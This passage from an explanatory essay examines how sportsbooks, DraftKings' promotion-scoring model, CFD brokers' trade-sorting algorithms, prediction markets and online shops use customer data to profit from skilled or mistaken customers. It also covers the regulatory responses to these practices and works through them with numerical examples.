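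A company that offers thousands of bets can't price them all correctly, so it needs some protection against customers who find the errors. It could lower the maximum stake on obscure bets for every customer, or delay live bets by a few seconds. Edelstein names two sportsbooks, Circa and Prime, that publish their limits and honour them whether customers win or lose, though he calls them exceptions.

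*Bonus abuse*, in which people open accounts mainly to collect promotional offers, is a weaker reason to limit stakes. A sportsbook can stop sending those customers bonuses and still accept their ordinary bets.

Steffen also said that limits protect the integrity of sporting events. A cap on bets reduces what someone can win by fixing a match, but a fixer can use a new account or a friend's. Rhodes worries that restrictions may drive customers to open multiple accounts, which undermines the controls that help identify threats to integrity. Limits on individual customers could therefore make match-fixing harder to detect.

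None of these arguments explains why sportsbooks raise limits for customers who don't beat the closing odds. Sportsbooks could protect themselves against skilled bettors, bonus hunters and match-fixers with only the standard limit and lower ones. Raising limits even undermines the integrity argument, since a fixer could lose for a while to get a higher limit and then place a much larger bet.

The sportsbook's income explains it better. In the table, the skilled customer has the 5-cent advantage calculated earlier, and the losing customer loses 7.5 cents per dollar, as the average participant did in the Stanford study by Brown and colleagues.

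| | Stake factor | Maximum bet | Sportsbook's average result per maximum bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled customer | 1 | $1,000 | −$50 |
| Skilled customer, limited | 0.02 | $20 | −$1 |
| Losing customer | 1 | $1,000 | +$75 |
| Losing customer, raised | 5 | $5,000 | +$375 |

A sportsbook could reply that larger bets from the losing customer are safe, because her record shows that she doesn't know more than it does. That is a fair description of the risk, but the sportsbook gains from raising her limit because she loses.

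Whether this exploits her depends on whether she would bet as much if she knew what it cost. A rich fan might, but many participants in the Stanford study probably wouldn't. The sportsbook records how her odds compare with the closing odds, which would help her judge her prospects. It can use that record to offer her a higher limit without showing her the record. CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* (2026) reports that companies also offer extravagant perks to customers who are losing large sums.

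### How much of this is automated

Outsiders know little about how large a part software plays in deciding which bettors to limit. In April 2025 the Massachusetts commission asked sportsbooks whether they used artificial intelligence or similar technology to change stake factors or choose VIPs, and promised to keep their answers confidential.

Some steps are clearly automatic. A sportsbook can't have a person calculate the closing line value of every bet, and it enforces a stake limit the moment a customer tries to exceed it. Fanatics told some customers it had limited that their behaviour matched "a network of restricted users", which suggests that software compares accounts. People are also involved at least sometimes. Bookmakers held some of the bets placed by Kaunitz and colleagues for manual inspection.

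The system therefore seems closest to a scoring model, but no public information shows who sets the thresholds or whether anyone reviews an account before its limit changes. The commission is still trying to find out. After a New York Times investigation, it told staff in September 2026 to question DraftKings and survey all licensed operators (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*).

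### What Massachusetts has done

Sportsbooks have wide legal freedom to limit customers. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Minimum and Maximum Wagers; Additional Wagering Requirements* lets an operator limit a customer's bets for any reason it considers necessary or appropriate. Rhodes says that operators in Britain may also refuse customers for winning, though they may not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex.

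With the September 2025 results, Massachusetts staff gave the commissioners a list of options:

- Require sportsbooks to notify customers whom they limit.
- Require them to explain on their platforms and in their house rules what behaviour can lead to a limit.
- Require written procedures for setting stake factors, and regular reports on limited customers.
- Require a person to review every limited account every six months.
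- Audit the sportsbooks and collect more data.
- Study a cap on the share of customers a sportsbook may limit.
- Study proportionate limits, under which a sportsbook that cuts one customer to 1 percent of the standard stake could raise nobody above 199 percent.

A consultant at the meeting told the commissioners that the best solution was instead to open the market to prediction markets, betting exchanges and sportsbooks that welcome skilled bettors (Dorson, 2025). An exchange matches customers with each other and charges a commission, so it doesn't lose money when one of them wins.

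The commissioners chose to make sportsbooks notify the customers they limit, and unanimously approved the rule in February 2026. Edelstein (2026), in *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why*, called it the first rule in any American state to regulate limits. Since 1 June 2026, a sportsbook that limits a customer has had 48 hours to tell her so, explain why, and specify which bets are affected. It must notify her again each time it lowers the limit further, and it must also notify customers whom it limited before the rule took effect. The commission plans to audit the notices, and its staff said that phrases such as "due to a business decision" would not be specific enough.

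The first notices were only slightly more informative. *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They're Limited* (Edelstein, 2026) quotes a DraftKings letter that gave the reason as "activity indicative of indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency". Another customer's letter gave a different reason but had the same doubled "indicative of", so DraftKings was evidently filling in a template. Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits* reports that some customers said sportsbooks had closed their accounts instead of sending a notice. A commission spokesperson replied that the rule had not been written with closures in mind, and the commission said it would follow up if they became widespread.

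Even a well-written notice goes to the customers who need it least, because people who bet on mispriced odds for a living can usually guess why a sportsbook has limited them. The rule doesn't require sportsbooks to notify customers whose limits have gone up, although learning that they regularly get odds worse than the closing odds might change how much those customers bet. Of the listed options, only proportionate limits would directly restrict how far a sportsbook can raise losing customers' stake limits, and staff proposed them only as a subject for research.

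## The DraftKings model that chose who received promotions

Besides limiting how much a customer may bet, a gambling company can change how much she wants to bet by offering promotions, such as free bets or casino credit. On 19 September 2026 The New York Times published an investigation into how DraftKings decided who got promotions. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) quotes it at length. The company's online casino, where customers play games such as blackjack and digital slots, is central to the story. DraftKings offers these games in only a fraction of the places where it operates, but they bring in a third of its revenue.

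### What former employees said

Jayden Butts, a former data analyst at DraftKings, told the Times that his job was to test a new machine-learning model on real casino customers. Data scientists had trained it on historical data. Each week the model used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score. Staff called this score "elasticity", economists' term for how strongly people respond to a change, usually in price. The company classed customers with below-average scores as "inelastic" and marked them for fewer incentives.

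Butts said the core question was "Is this person going to give us more than we're ..." If the answer was yes, he said, "open the floodgates." Tupikova (2026), in *NYT: DraftKings Scored Customers by Expected Losses and Shelved a Harm Model*, dates the model to 2023 and reports that it ranked players by how much they would lose per promotion.

Butts spoke under his own name, as did Jake Shannin, who worked on a separate model for predicting gambling problems. Two other former employees, whom Defector doesn't name, said they had warned that this kind of targeting could exploit problem gamblers. They said the company told them not to put any protections in place.

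These statements are good evidence of what DraftKings wanted the model to do but weaker evidence of its effects, because the former employees quoted give no figures for how many customers received extra bonuses, how much more those customers lost or how many of them had a gambling problem. The employees also don't say how widely DraftKings used the model after the test.

### How an uplift model works

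An ordinary sales forecast predicts how much a customer will spend. An *uplift model* predicts how much an offer will change her behaviour. In effect it makes two forecasts, one with the offer and one without, and subtracts the second from the first. For a casino, let *L*₁ be the customer's expected loss if she gets a bonus, *L*₀ her expected loss if she doesn't, and *b* the cost of the bonus. Sending it is profitable when

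*L*₁ − *L*₀ > *b*.

Suppose the bonus costs the casino 20 dollars and there are three customers:

| | Expected loss without the bonus | Expected loss with it | Increase | Casino's gain after paying for the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First customer | $10 | $60 | $50 | +$30 |
| Second customer | $10 | $12 | $2 | −$18 |
| Third customer | $200 | $205 | $5 | −$15 |

The casino sends the bonus only to the first customer. The third loses far more than anyone else, but she would do so without a bonus, so sending her one is mostly a waste. The second may be a sophisticated customer who plays with the free money and then stops. The casino can reasonably stop sending her bonuses, since she can still play on the same terms as everybody else.

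The difference is hard to estimate because the casino never sees what the same customer would have done in the same week without the bonus. The usual solution is to send the bonus to a random group and compare them with similar customers who didn't get it. If staff used to send bonuses to people who were about to bet heavily anyway, a model trained on those historical records would overestimate how much the bonuses increased betting. This is one reason to test such a model on live customers, as Butts did.

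The name "elasticity" and Butts's description suggest that DraftKings built an uplift model, or something close to one. But a ranking by loss per promotion could also come from a cruder score based on total losses, which would favour the third customer over the first.

### How the target can select people with gambling problems

On most casino games the house keeps a fixed average share of what people stake. If that share is 5 percent, the first customer loses 10 dollars on average when she stakes 200. The 20-dollar bonus leads her to stake another 1,000 dollars, which raises her average loss to 60 dollars.

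One harmless explanation is that she is a wealthy player with accounts at several casinos who gambles her usual amount at whichever one offers a bonus. But someone who finds it hard to stop once she has started would respond in the same way, and a model trained to find large increases isn't trained to tell the two apart.

The model also doesn't need a variable called "gambling problem" to pick out customers who may have one. How Gambling Works' *Why Professional Gamblers Act like Addicts* lists behaviour that experts associate with problem gambling, including chasing losses, making lots of deposits, checking scores at all hours and betting on Russian table tennis. Much of this would show up in an ordinary record of a customer's recent activity. Some professional bettors now imitate these habits so that sportsbooks won't limit their accounts. One of them, Rufus Peabody, said the best strategy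 for keeping an account is "to try to look like you're a degenerate gambler". He evidently thinks sportsbooks value customers who show signs of a gambling problem.

The size of the effect depends on how much the two groups differ. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 customers have a gambling problem, and that 60 percent of them respond to a bonus as the first customer does, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. The model would select 30 people with a problem and 95 without one. People with a problem would make up 5 percent of all customers but 24 percent of those who got bonuses. Most recipients would still not have a problem, so the company could truthfully describe the typical recipient as someone who gambles for fun.

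These numbers are invented. To find the real ones, DraftKings would have to compare its elasticity scores with some estimate of which customers were at risk.

### The shelved harm models

Shannin's team had built a model that could have supplied such an estimate, using customer data to predict who might become a problem gambler. Shannin told the Times that "even with simple rules" the team could predict better than chance which customers would eventually need help. In early 2025 the team prepared to present the model to company officials, including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gambling officer, but the meeting was called off on the day it was due to take place. According to two former employees, DraftKings also shelved two other attempts to build similar algorithms.

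Kalani confirmed that company leaders had made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling. She said they decided this because "it wasn't evidence-based" and the existing system was a "better methodology".

A model that merely beats guessing can do harm if a company relies on it too heavily. Suppose Shannin's model had caught 60 percent of the customers with a problem and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others. In the group of 1,000, it would have flagged 125 people, 95 of them wrongly. Closing all 125 accounts would have been unfair to most of their owners. But with a gentler response, such as leaving flagged customers off the list for bonuses, the 95 would only have missed a few free bets. The elasticity model must have made mistakes too, and DraftKings was still willing to try it on customers.

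FanDuel, DraftKings' main rival, uses machine learning for a narrower version of this task. In an August 2026 letter to members of Congress, it described a system launched in 2025 that detects when a deposit doesn't fit a customer's established pattern. This shows that FanDuel found some automated detection worth using, but it doesn't prove that DraftKings was wrong about Shannin's model, because spotting an unusual deposit is easier than predicting addiction.

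### ProPublica's test

A week after the Times investigation, Pearson and Alcantara (2026), in *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP*, described a test of DraftKings' safeguards. Pearson, a reporter at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, had been a cautious $40 bettor. For ten weeks he deliberately bet recklessly, guided by professional bettors, recovering addicts and addiction specialists. He chased losses, staked as much as $1,500 on a game, bet on live Czech table tennis and played 500 rounds of blackjack in one weekend.

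About a week in, he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night. The next day DraftKings emailed him an invitation to try out for its VIP programme. He became a VIP with a personal host after three weeks and about $6,000 of losses, as he recounts in *I Investigated the Online Sports Betting Industry. DraftKings Shut Down My Account* (2026). He lost $10,000 in all.

His first "responsible gaming" prompt came after a week of heavy losses, but DraftKings sent it because the law required it, regardless of how he was betting. He clicked "I Understand" and continued. Later he opted into tools meant to slow him down, but the app's design and promotions kept encouraging him to bet.

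The test covered one account, and Pearson couldn't see whether software or an employee had picked him for the VIP programme. It also isn't direct evidence about the 2023 casino model. DraftKings may have taken him for a well-off newcomer who could afford to lose $1,800 in a night, but it had little basis for assuming so, since a week of reckless betting doesn't reveal a customer's income.

*He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026) follows a customer who was addicted to betting. Joe Early, a restaurant manager in his twenties, bet more than a million dollars over two years and lost more than $100,000. Soon after he joined DraftKings, a representative invited him three times to try the VIP programme. He rose to its second-highest tier, and his perks included an evening on the Boston Celtics' court with former players.

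On the way up, Early crossed thresholds that DraftKings says it uses to identify potential problem gamblers. The company sent him nearly 300 responsible gaming messages, or about three a week. Early doesn't remember any of them interrupting his betting, and offered one possible reason: "You're getting pummeled with promos at the same time." His case counts against Kalani's claim that the existing system was better, because the thresholds fitted him reasonably well but crossing them didn't stop the perks.

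### The report on FanDuel

CBS News published a story about FanDuel the day after the Times investigation. In Defector's summary, a former FanDuel employee said the company had used customer data to find people who were taking a break from gambling and entice them back. He claimed that FanDuel didn't cut off problem gamblers, and recalled people telling him, "we don't want to slow them down from placing a bet".

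FanDuel told Congress in a letter that it doesn't contact customers who have taken a formal timeout, which can last from three days to a year, or who have excluded themselves for longer. Both accounts could be true, because someone who stops opening the app hasn't taken a formal timeout.

An uplift model would tend to rank such people highly if a bonus could bring them back. Without the offer they would lose nothing, so everything they lose after accepting it counts as an increase. Some of them have only lost interest in betting for a while, but others are trying to quit. The former employee didn't say that FanDuel used an uplift model, and the company could reach the same people with a simple list of inactive accounts.

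Joe Maloney, president of the Sports Betting Alliance, an industry group, replied that problem gamblers are rare and that FanDuel lets customers set their own betting and deposit limits.

### DraftKings' defence

Kalani told the Times that the tools the former employees described are no different from those other companies use to market their products. DraftKings hadn't hidden the general practice. Melendez (2023) reported in *DraftKings: Generative AI is Moving Faster Than Anyone Could've Expected* that the company had long used AI to target advertising.

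She is right about the method. A supermarket also does best by sending coupons to shoppers whose spending will rise by more than the coupons cost. But a supermarket shopper can see the price, whereas a casino player's price is her average loss, which she may never have worked out. Kalani also argues that customers who bet within their means are paying for entertainment, but that depends on their knowing roughly what it costs. In the Stanford study, sports bettors on average expected to break even. If casino players are similarly mistaken, then some of the money a well-aimed bonus earns comes from exploiting them.

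Jason Robins, the chief executive, had answered an earlier version of the criticism. Burleigh (2024), in *DraftKings CEO rebuffs argument that AI could make sports betting more addictive*, quotes him as saying, "There is some onus on the individual." That is a fair argument about deposit limits, which customers can set for themselves, but it is less convincing about promotions, because customers don't choose which ones the company sends them and can't see the score it uses to decide.

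Three Democrats in Congress, including Senator Richard Blumenthal, had been questioning FanDuel about its VIP programme since August. In October, they extended their questions to DraftKings and five other companies (Tupikova, 2026, *Blumenthal Widens VIP Probe to Sportsbooks, Kalshi and Polymarket*).

DraftKings replied to Congress in November. It denied targeting likely losers but withheld figures on losses and revenue (Tupikova, 2026, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*). It also denied aiming its VIP programme at problem gamblers and described its safeguards, host checks and limits on the use of AI (Mitic, 2026, *DraftKings Rejects VIP Targeting Claims in Congress Reply*).

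DraftKings's denial is hard to reconcile with Butts's account, unless the company means that it looks for customers who respond to promotions and that their losses are incidental. This distinction hardly matters in a casino, because almost everyone who plays for long enough loses. Figures on how much the highest-scoring customers lost, and how many later needed help, would do more to settle the question than a description of safeguards.

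### The lawsuit and the state inquiries

On 30 September 2026 a bettor filed a proposed class action against DraftKings in Boston. The suit accuses the company of using customers' data to find those most likely to lose and aiming promotions at them (Tupikova, 2026, *Bettor Sues DraftKings, Alleging Its AI Model Steered Promotions to Likely Losers*). DraftKings denies wrongdoing. The claims are still allegations, and a judge would have to certify the class before the bettor could represent other customers. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the bettor could seek documents showing how DraftKings scored customers and used the scores.

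The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's inquiry could reveal similar information sooner and show whether other operators score customers this way. In early October, ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026) reported that Massachusetts was investigating and Maine regulators were monitoring the matter. But the public would learn little if the Massachusetts commission again promised to keep operators' answers confidential.

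*Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (Pearson, 2026) reports that on 15 October Louisiana's Gaming Control Board put off renewing DraftKings' five-year licence. The board issued a four-month permit instead, while investigators look into the Times and ProPublica reports.

Ohio regulators have proposed limiting when betting apps can send advertisements to customers who have opted into responsible gaming tools. This would address one of Pearson's findings, but a company could still use elasticity scores to choose which other customers receive promotions. New York's proposed ban on AI-tailored gambling offers targets the scoring itself.

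### What people chose and what the model learned

Staff at DraftKings decided to have a model score customers by how profitably they would respond to a promotion. They also chose the data it would use and decided to cut back on incentives for anyone who scored below average. The model learned which patterns of play went with a high score. Staff didn't have to know what those patterns were, and they may have wanted only to stop wasting money on bonuses.

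But if the two former employees are right, someone at the company heard the warning about problem gamblers and decided against protections. DraftKings could have kept the model and added a rule that no one who seemed to have a gambling problem would get a bonus. In the invented group of 1,000 customers, suppose the casino gains 30 dollars from each of the 125 people the model selects, or 3,750 dollars in total. A rule that perfectly identified the 30 of them with a gambling problem would cost the casino 900 dollars. People had to decide whether to give up that money, though the model could help them estimate the amount.

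## Brokers and market makers that sort traders by skill

Like a sportsbook, a firm that trades shares or currencies with its customers worries that some of them know more than it does. A sportsbook can cut those customers' stake factors, but financial firms more often charge everybody a little extra, or let skilled customers trade freely and pass the risk to someone else.

### How a market maker sets its prices

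*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) analyses a market maker that can't tell its customers apart. It posts an *ask*, the price at which it will sell one share, and a *bid*, the price at which it will buy one. Traders arrive one at a time, and each buys, sells or leaves. Some are informed, because they have private information or are unusually good at interpreting public information. The others trade for personal reasons. Competition keeps the market maker's expected profit on each trade at zero.

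Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either 90 or 110 dollars, with equal chances. One trader in five knows which, and the others buy or sell at random. If the share is worth 110, all the informed traders and half of the others buy, which makes 60 percent of traders. If it is worth 90, only 40 percent buy. A purchase therefore raises the chance that the share is worth 110 from 50 to 60 percent, and the market maker has to allow for this before it sells:

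ask = 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 = 102.

By the same reasoning, the market maker's bid is 98 dollars. Out of every 100 traders, the 20 informed ones gain 8 dollars each and the 80 uninformed ones lose an average of 2 dollars each. The gains and losses both total 160 dollars, so the market maker breaks even.

The trades also make the price more accurate. After one purchase, the market maker raises its estimate of the share's value to $102 and moves its quotes to $100 and $103.85. If the share is really worth $110, the first 50 trades will typically include about ten more purchases than sales. By then the estimate will be $109.66, and the gap between bid and ask will have shrunk from $4 to about 28 cents. Glosten and Milgrom prove more generally that, if trade is reasonably balanced, the market maker's expectations and the informed traders' converge as trades accumulate.

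This is a useful benchmark for a market maker that informs its customers. It doesn't depend on anyone staying wrong about a share's value, and later traders get a more accurate price. Das built a program like this for a simulated market in *A Learning Market-Maker in the Glosten-Milgrom Model*. The program estimates a share's value as it changes and uses that estimate to set bid and ask prices.

If there are too many informed traders and a wide spread drives the others away, the market maker can't break even at any price, and trading stops. With no trades to reveal what the informed traders know, the market stays shut until the information gets out some other way. Refusing informed traders also keeps their information out of the price. In the example, the market maker could then quote 100 to everyone else, but it would still be quoting 100 when the share was worth 110.

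Glosten and Milgrom assume that traders are anonymous, as they are on many exchanges. A broker usually knows exactly who is trading.

### Contracts for difference and the two books

A *contract for difference* (CFD) is a leveraged bet on a price. The client never owns the share or currency, and she and the broker settle the change in its price when she closes the contract. Under limits introduced by the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA (2018), a client must deposit at least 200 dollars to bet on 1,000 dollars' worth of a company's shares. If she deposits the minimum and the shares fall by 10 percent, she loses half of her deposit, and the broker must start closing her positions.

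CFDs mostly trade outside exchanges. According to the *Report on Retail OTC Leveraged Products* (2018) from IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, the broker typically takes the other side of the client's bet. Some brokers then hedge by making a matching trade with a bank or another dealer, while others carry the full risk themselves. A broker can also decide client by client. The industry calls the hedged trades the "A-book" and the unhedged ones the "B-book".

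Suppose two clients each place a series of trades, and the broker earns 10 dollars from each client if it passes on all her trades.

| | Client's result after costs | Broker's result if it passes the trades on | Broker's result if it keeps them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled client | +$200 | +$10 | −$200 |
| Losing client | −$200 | +$10 | +$200 |

A broker that passes on every trade earns 20 dollars, one that keeps every trade breaks even, and one that passes on only the skilled client's trades earns 210 dollars.

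The skilled client is better off here than at a sportsbook because the broker doesn't need to refuse or limit her. She may never find out which book she is in. Sorting doesn't directly cost the losing client anything, since she would have lost the same 200 dollars in either book, but it changes the broker's incentives. If the broker passes her trades on, it gains when she trades often and stays solvent. If it keeps them, it gains when she loses, so it has little reason to warn her and some reason to encourage larger bets.

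### How many clients lose

Most CFD clients lose money. WealthBriefingAsia's *ESMA publishes decisions about contracts for differences and binary options* quotes a warning from the 2018 rules that 74 to 89 percent of retail accounts lose money. ESMA also required brokers to publish the percentage for their own clients. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority put the figure at about 80 percent in 2022, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

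Poland's financial regulator, the KNF, publishes newer figures on client results for all over-the-counter derivatives, including CFDs. In 2025, 72.2 percent of active clients lost money, up from 70.6 percent in 2024. The average result was a loss of 5,248 zlotys, or about 1,200 euros. That was the smallest average loss in five years, but the number of active clients rose by half to about 370,000, and total losses reached a record 2.68 billion zlotys (Chmiel 2026, *Poland's Forex and CFD Trader Pool Climbs 50% in 2025*).

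As with gambling, a high share of losers doesn't by itself prove that clients are making a mistake. The average loss is stronger evidence, because few people would say that trading currencies as a hobby is worth 1,200 euros a year to them. A few clients, however, use CFDs to hedge other investments.

Legal categories are a poor guide to who is sophisticated. In Australia, ASIC's *Risky business* (2026) reports that 70 percent of "wholesale" clients, who have fewer legal protections, made net losses in the 2023–24 financial year. The regulator is now checking whether brokers have misclassified retail clients as wholesale. In Britain, the FCA (2022) complained that some firms offered clients inducements to become "elective professionals" when the clients didn't meet the criteria. Reclassifying naive clients this way removes the rules that protect them.

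### Overnight charges

The clearest evidence of mistakes concerns fees. A client who holds a CFD overnight pays interest on the whole position, including the part covered by her own deposit. At 7 percent interest, holding a 1,000-dollar position for a year costs 70 dollars, which is 35 percent of a 200-dollar deposit.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of contracts for difference providers’ provision of price and value* (2025) found that brokers compete mainly on their spreads, while overnight rates vary widely without adequate justification. Some firms charged clients for holding bets on a falling price when other firms would have paid them. Brokers that showed an interest rate usually gave a daily rate, which is hard to compare with the cost of other borrowing. This pricing closely resembles that of Gabaix and Laibson's hotel, which advertises a low price and charges a lot for extras.

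Some clients hold two opposite bets on the same asset, so they gain nothing whichever way the price moves. All the firms the FCA surveyed allowed this, and charging overnight interest on both bets appeared to be standard practice. Several firms blamed this on their platforms or the charges they paid to hedge. A client who understood the arrangement would seem to have little reason to keep paying interest instead of closing both bets. In Australia, 28 brokers refunded more than 36 million Australian dollars to clients with opposing bets, because the brokers had broken ASIC's rules by discounting the deposits on those bets.

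Many British brokers now turn away applicants who fail a test of whether they understand CFDs, and some refuse people with low salaries or savings. These brokers give up some of the clients who are most likely to lose. But ASIC found that most Australian brokers did little or no monitoring of how clients fared after opening an account. A broker that sorts clients by their results already has much of the information it would need for this monitoring.

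### What the algorithms predict

Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt (2023), in *Detecting Toxic Flow*, designed a program that decides which trades a broker should keep. They call a trade "toxic" if the client could reverse it at a profit within a set time, such as 30 seconds. The program works in four steps:

1. When a trade arrives, it collects 183 facts about the market and the client, including the client's current position and the share of her past trades that were toxic.
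2. A neural network estimates the probability that the trade will be toxic.
3. If the probability is above a cutoff, the broker passes the trade on. Otherwise it keeps it.
4. Once the outcome is known, the network updates itself, which takes less than a millisecond.

The researchers tested it on euro–dollar trades by six clients of a London broker, LMAX, between June and October 2022. The typical trade was for 2,000 euros. The median toxic trade cost the broker about 14 cents, and the median harmless one earned it about 16 cents. If those medians were also the averages, the broker would expect to profit from keeping a trade as long as its chance of being toxic was below 16 / (14 + 16), or 53 percent.

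The network made more money than three simpler methods. One of these followed the common industry practice of rating clients instead of individual trades, and it predicted no better than chance. Still, the network did substantially worse without client-specific information. The profits are somewhat overstated because the researchers reported each method at whichever cutoff turned out best and ignored the effect of the broker's own hedging on prices.

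A trade can be "toxic" even if the trader isn't informed. About half of all trades became toxic within 20 seconds and 71 percent within 70 seconds, largely because prices wander and most trades are briefly in profit sooner or later. The program therefore predicts price movements over the next few seconds. It isn't designed to find out what a client misunderstands. The clients in the test also weren't typical amateurs, since one of them made 312,073 trades in under four months.

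Two related papers treat clients as more or less informed, but neither shows an algorithm learning their biases. *Unwinding Toxic Flow with Partial Information* (2024) models a trading desk that has to infer how informed its clients' orders are. The desk maximises its daily profit, adjusted for risk. Keeping trades saves it the cost of hedging but exposes it to clients who know more. *A Simple Strategy to Deal with Toxic Flow* (2025) derives a rule that a broker with informed and uninformed clients can train directly on its data.

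Reinforcement learning gives a market-making program more freedom, because the program learns by trial and error which quotes earn the most. Spooner and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a program on historical order data. They rewarded it for trading profit, but less for gains from holding shares while the price rose. The program had no information about clients' identities, and the recorded traders couldn't respond to its quotes, so it couldn't have learned to manipulate particular people.

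These programs were built to avoid losses to better-informed traders. But a broker also profits more if the program takes the other side of trades by clients who regularly buy at bad moments. A program rewarded for profit and given each client's record could learn to identify these clients without distinguishing bias from lack of information. This would be more worrying if the program could also choose their leverage, their bonuses or the messages they receive, because it could then increase their losses as well as predict them.

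### Prediction markets

On a prediction market such as Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. *Makers* post prices and *takers* accept them. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found that cheap Kalshi contracts win less often than their prices imply, and that takers do worse on average than makers.

Suppose a 5-cent contract wins 4 percent of the time. The buyer loses an average of 1 cent, or 20 percent of her money. The seller gains the same cent but has to put up 95 cents to earn it, a return of about 1 percent. Long shots can therefore be bad bets for buyers without making any one sale very profitable.

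Becker (2026), in *The Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets*, also found that money on Kalshi moves from takers to makers. He attributed this largely to takers' preference for long shots and for betting that something will happen, rather than to makers' better forecasts. This explanation is closer to Levitt's account of sportsbooks than to Glosten and Milgrom's model, in which the market maker gains only enough to cover its losses to informed traders. As in sports betting, though, some takers may knowingly pay extra for the excitement.

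An exchange limits what market makers can do. They can't see whom they are trading with, so they can't turn away skilled customers. Anyone who thinks long shots are overpriced can also offer to sell them for less.

This protection is weaker if the exchange owns a market maker, because the exchange could give it faster access or information about customers. Kalshi's affiliate, Kalshi Trading, trades on its platform. Customers who sued Kalshi in late 2025 argued that they were in effect betting against the house, while Kalshi maintained that its affiliate gets no special treatment. The affiliate's profits alone wouldn't settle this, because a market maker can make or lose money with or without special treatment. The data the affiliate receives and the time it receives them matter more.

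### Whether sorting gets ordinary traders better prices

Brokers and market makers can defend sorting by arguing that uninformed customers are cheaper to serve. American stockbrokers such as Robinhood send most of their customers' orders to *wholesalers*, large trading firms that fill the orders themselves and often pay the broker for them. Wholesalers want these orders because small investors rarely know something the market doesn't. Wholesalers can therefore offer them better prices than an exchange, where any order might come from someone better informed.

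Suppose a wholesaler in the earlier example takes 40 of the 80 uninformed traders and none of the 20 informed ones. It can sell to them at 100 dollars instead of 102 and still break even. But a third of the traders left on the exchange are now informed, so the ask there rises from 102 dollars to 103.33.

If competition pushes the wholesaler's price down to 100.50, its customers pay 1.50 less than in the original market. If the wholesaler charges 102.50, it can truthfully advertise a price 83 cents better than the exchange's, although its customers pay 50 cents more than in the original market. The uninformed traders who stayed on the exchange are worse off in both cases.

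Real customers usually get better prices than the exchanges quote, but how much better depends on their broker. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *The 'Actual Retail Price' of Equity Trades*, placed identical orders through several brokers at the same moment. Wholesalers systematically gave some brokers' customers better prices than others', and the payments they made to brokers didn't explain the differences. This weakens the simple claim that customers fund those payments by getting worse prices, and shows that wholesalers don't automatically pass on all their savings to customers.

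In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Robinhood, in its early years, had accepted worse prices for its customers in return for higher payments to itself. It also found that, overall, the worse prices cost customers more than they saved by not paying commission. Robinhood settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The defence is therefore sound when firms compete on the price the customer finally pays and she or her broker can check it. CFD clients are in a weaker position because the broker sets the price, takes the other side of the trade and adds an overnight charge that few people compare. Most firms in the FCA's review didn't consider the prices they paid to hedge when they assessed whether clients were getting good value. A better price also only partly helps a client who overestimates her skill, because a narrower spread makes each trade cheaper but may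 encourage her to trade more.

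## Personalised prices in online shops

*Personalised pricing* means charging people different prices for the same thing based on data about them. American regulators and campaigners often call it surveillance pricing. Shops study their customers mainly to find out how much they will pay, since they don't face a market maker's risk of losing money to better-informed traders.

Most changing prices are not personalised. Hotels and airlines charge more in busy seasons, and ride-hailing apps add surge charges when demand is high, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Price is Right* (2026) describes. In PBS's *How online retailers are using AI to adjust prices*, Jay Stanley compares this to charging more for an umbrella when it rains. Everyone who buys an umbrella at that moment pays the same price.

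Shops also test prices by showing different ones to customers at random and counting how many buy at each price. A customer who misunderstands the product is therefore no more likely to get the high price than one who understands it.

A shop may profit from customers' mistakes with surge prices or random prices, but it can single out a customer for her mistake only if the price depends on data about her, such as her location, her past purchases or what she clicked on a minute ago. A personal coupon has the same effect as a personal price, since an 80-dollar product with a 30-dollar coupon costs 50 dollars.

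### Paying for a mistaken belief

*Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (Bar-Gill, 2019) argues that the most a customer will pay for something reflects her mistaken beliefs as well as what it is worth to her. Economists usually assume that it reflects only the worth. In one of the paper's examples, two people would get the same benefit from a health club, and both will go no more than once a month, but the one who expects to go every week will pay more for the membership than the one who knows how rarely he will go. Similarly, someone who wrongly expects never to pay a credit card's late fees will accept a higher annual fee.

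Now suppose a shop has an algorithm that estimates the most each customer will pay and charges her that amount. Three customers look at the same product:

| | Worth to her | What she thinks it is worth | Price | Her gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keen customer | $80 | $80 | $80 | $0 |
| Mistaken customer | $50 | $80 | $80 | −$30 |
| Less keen customer | $50 | $50 | $50 | $0 |

The customer who values a product highly and the customer who overestimates its value behave the same way at the checkout. Both would buy at 60 dollars or 75, and both would refuse at 85. An algorithm trained on purchases therefore gives them the same price, and the shop would earn nothing extra by telling them apart. Bar-Gill writes that sellers "need to know only the full, albeit misguided" amount that a customer will pay. This complicates one of his proposals, to make sellers tell each customer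 what the product is really worth to her, because he concedes that they may not know.

If the product costs 40 dollars to supply, the shop makes 40 dollars on the mistaken customer. It would make only 10 if she understood what she was buying, so 30 dollars of its profit comes from exploiting her. If the product costs 60 dollars to supply, the sale shouldn't happen, because the shop gains 20 dollars and she loses 30, a combined loss of 10 dollars.

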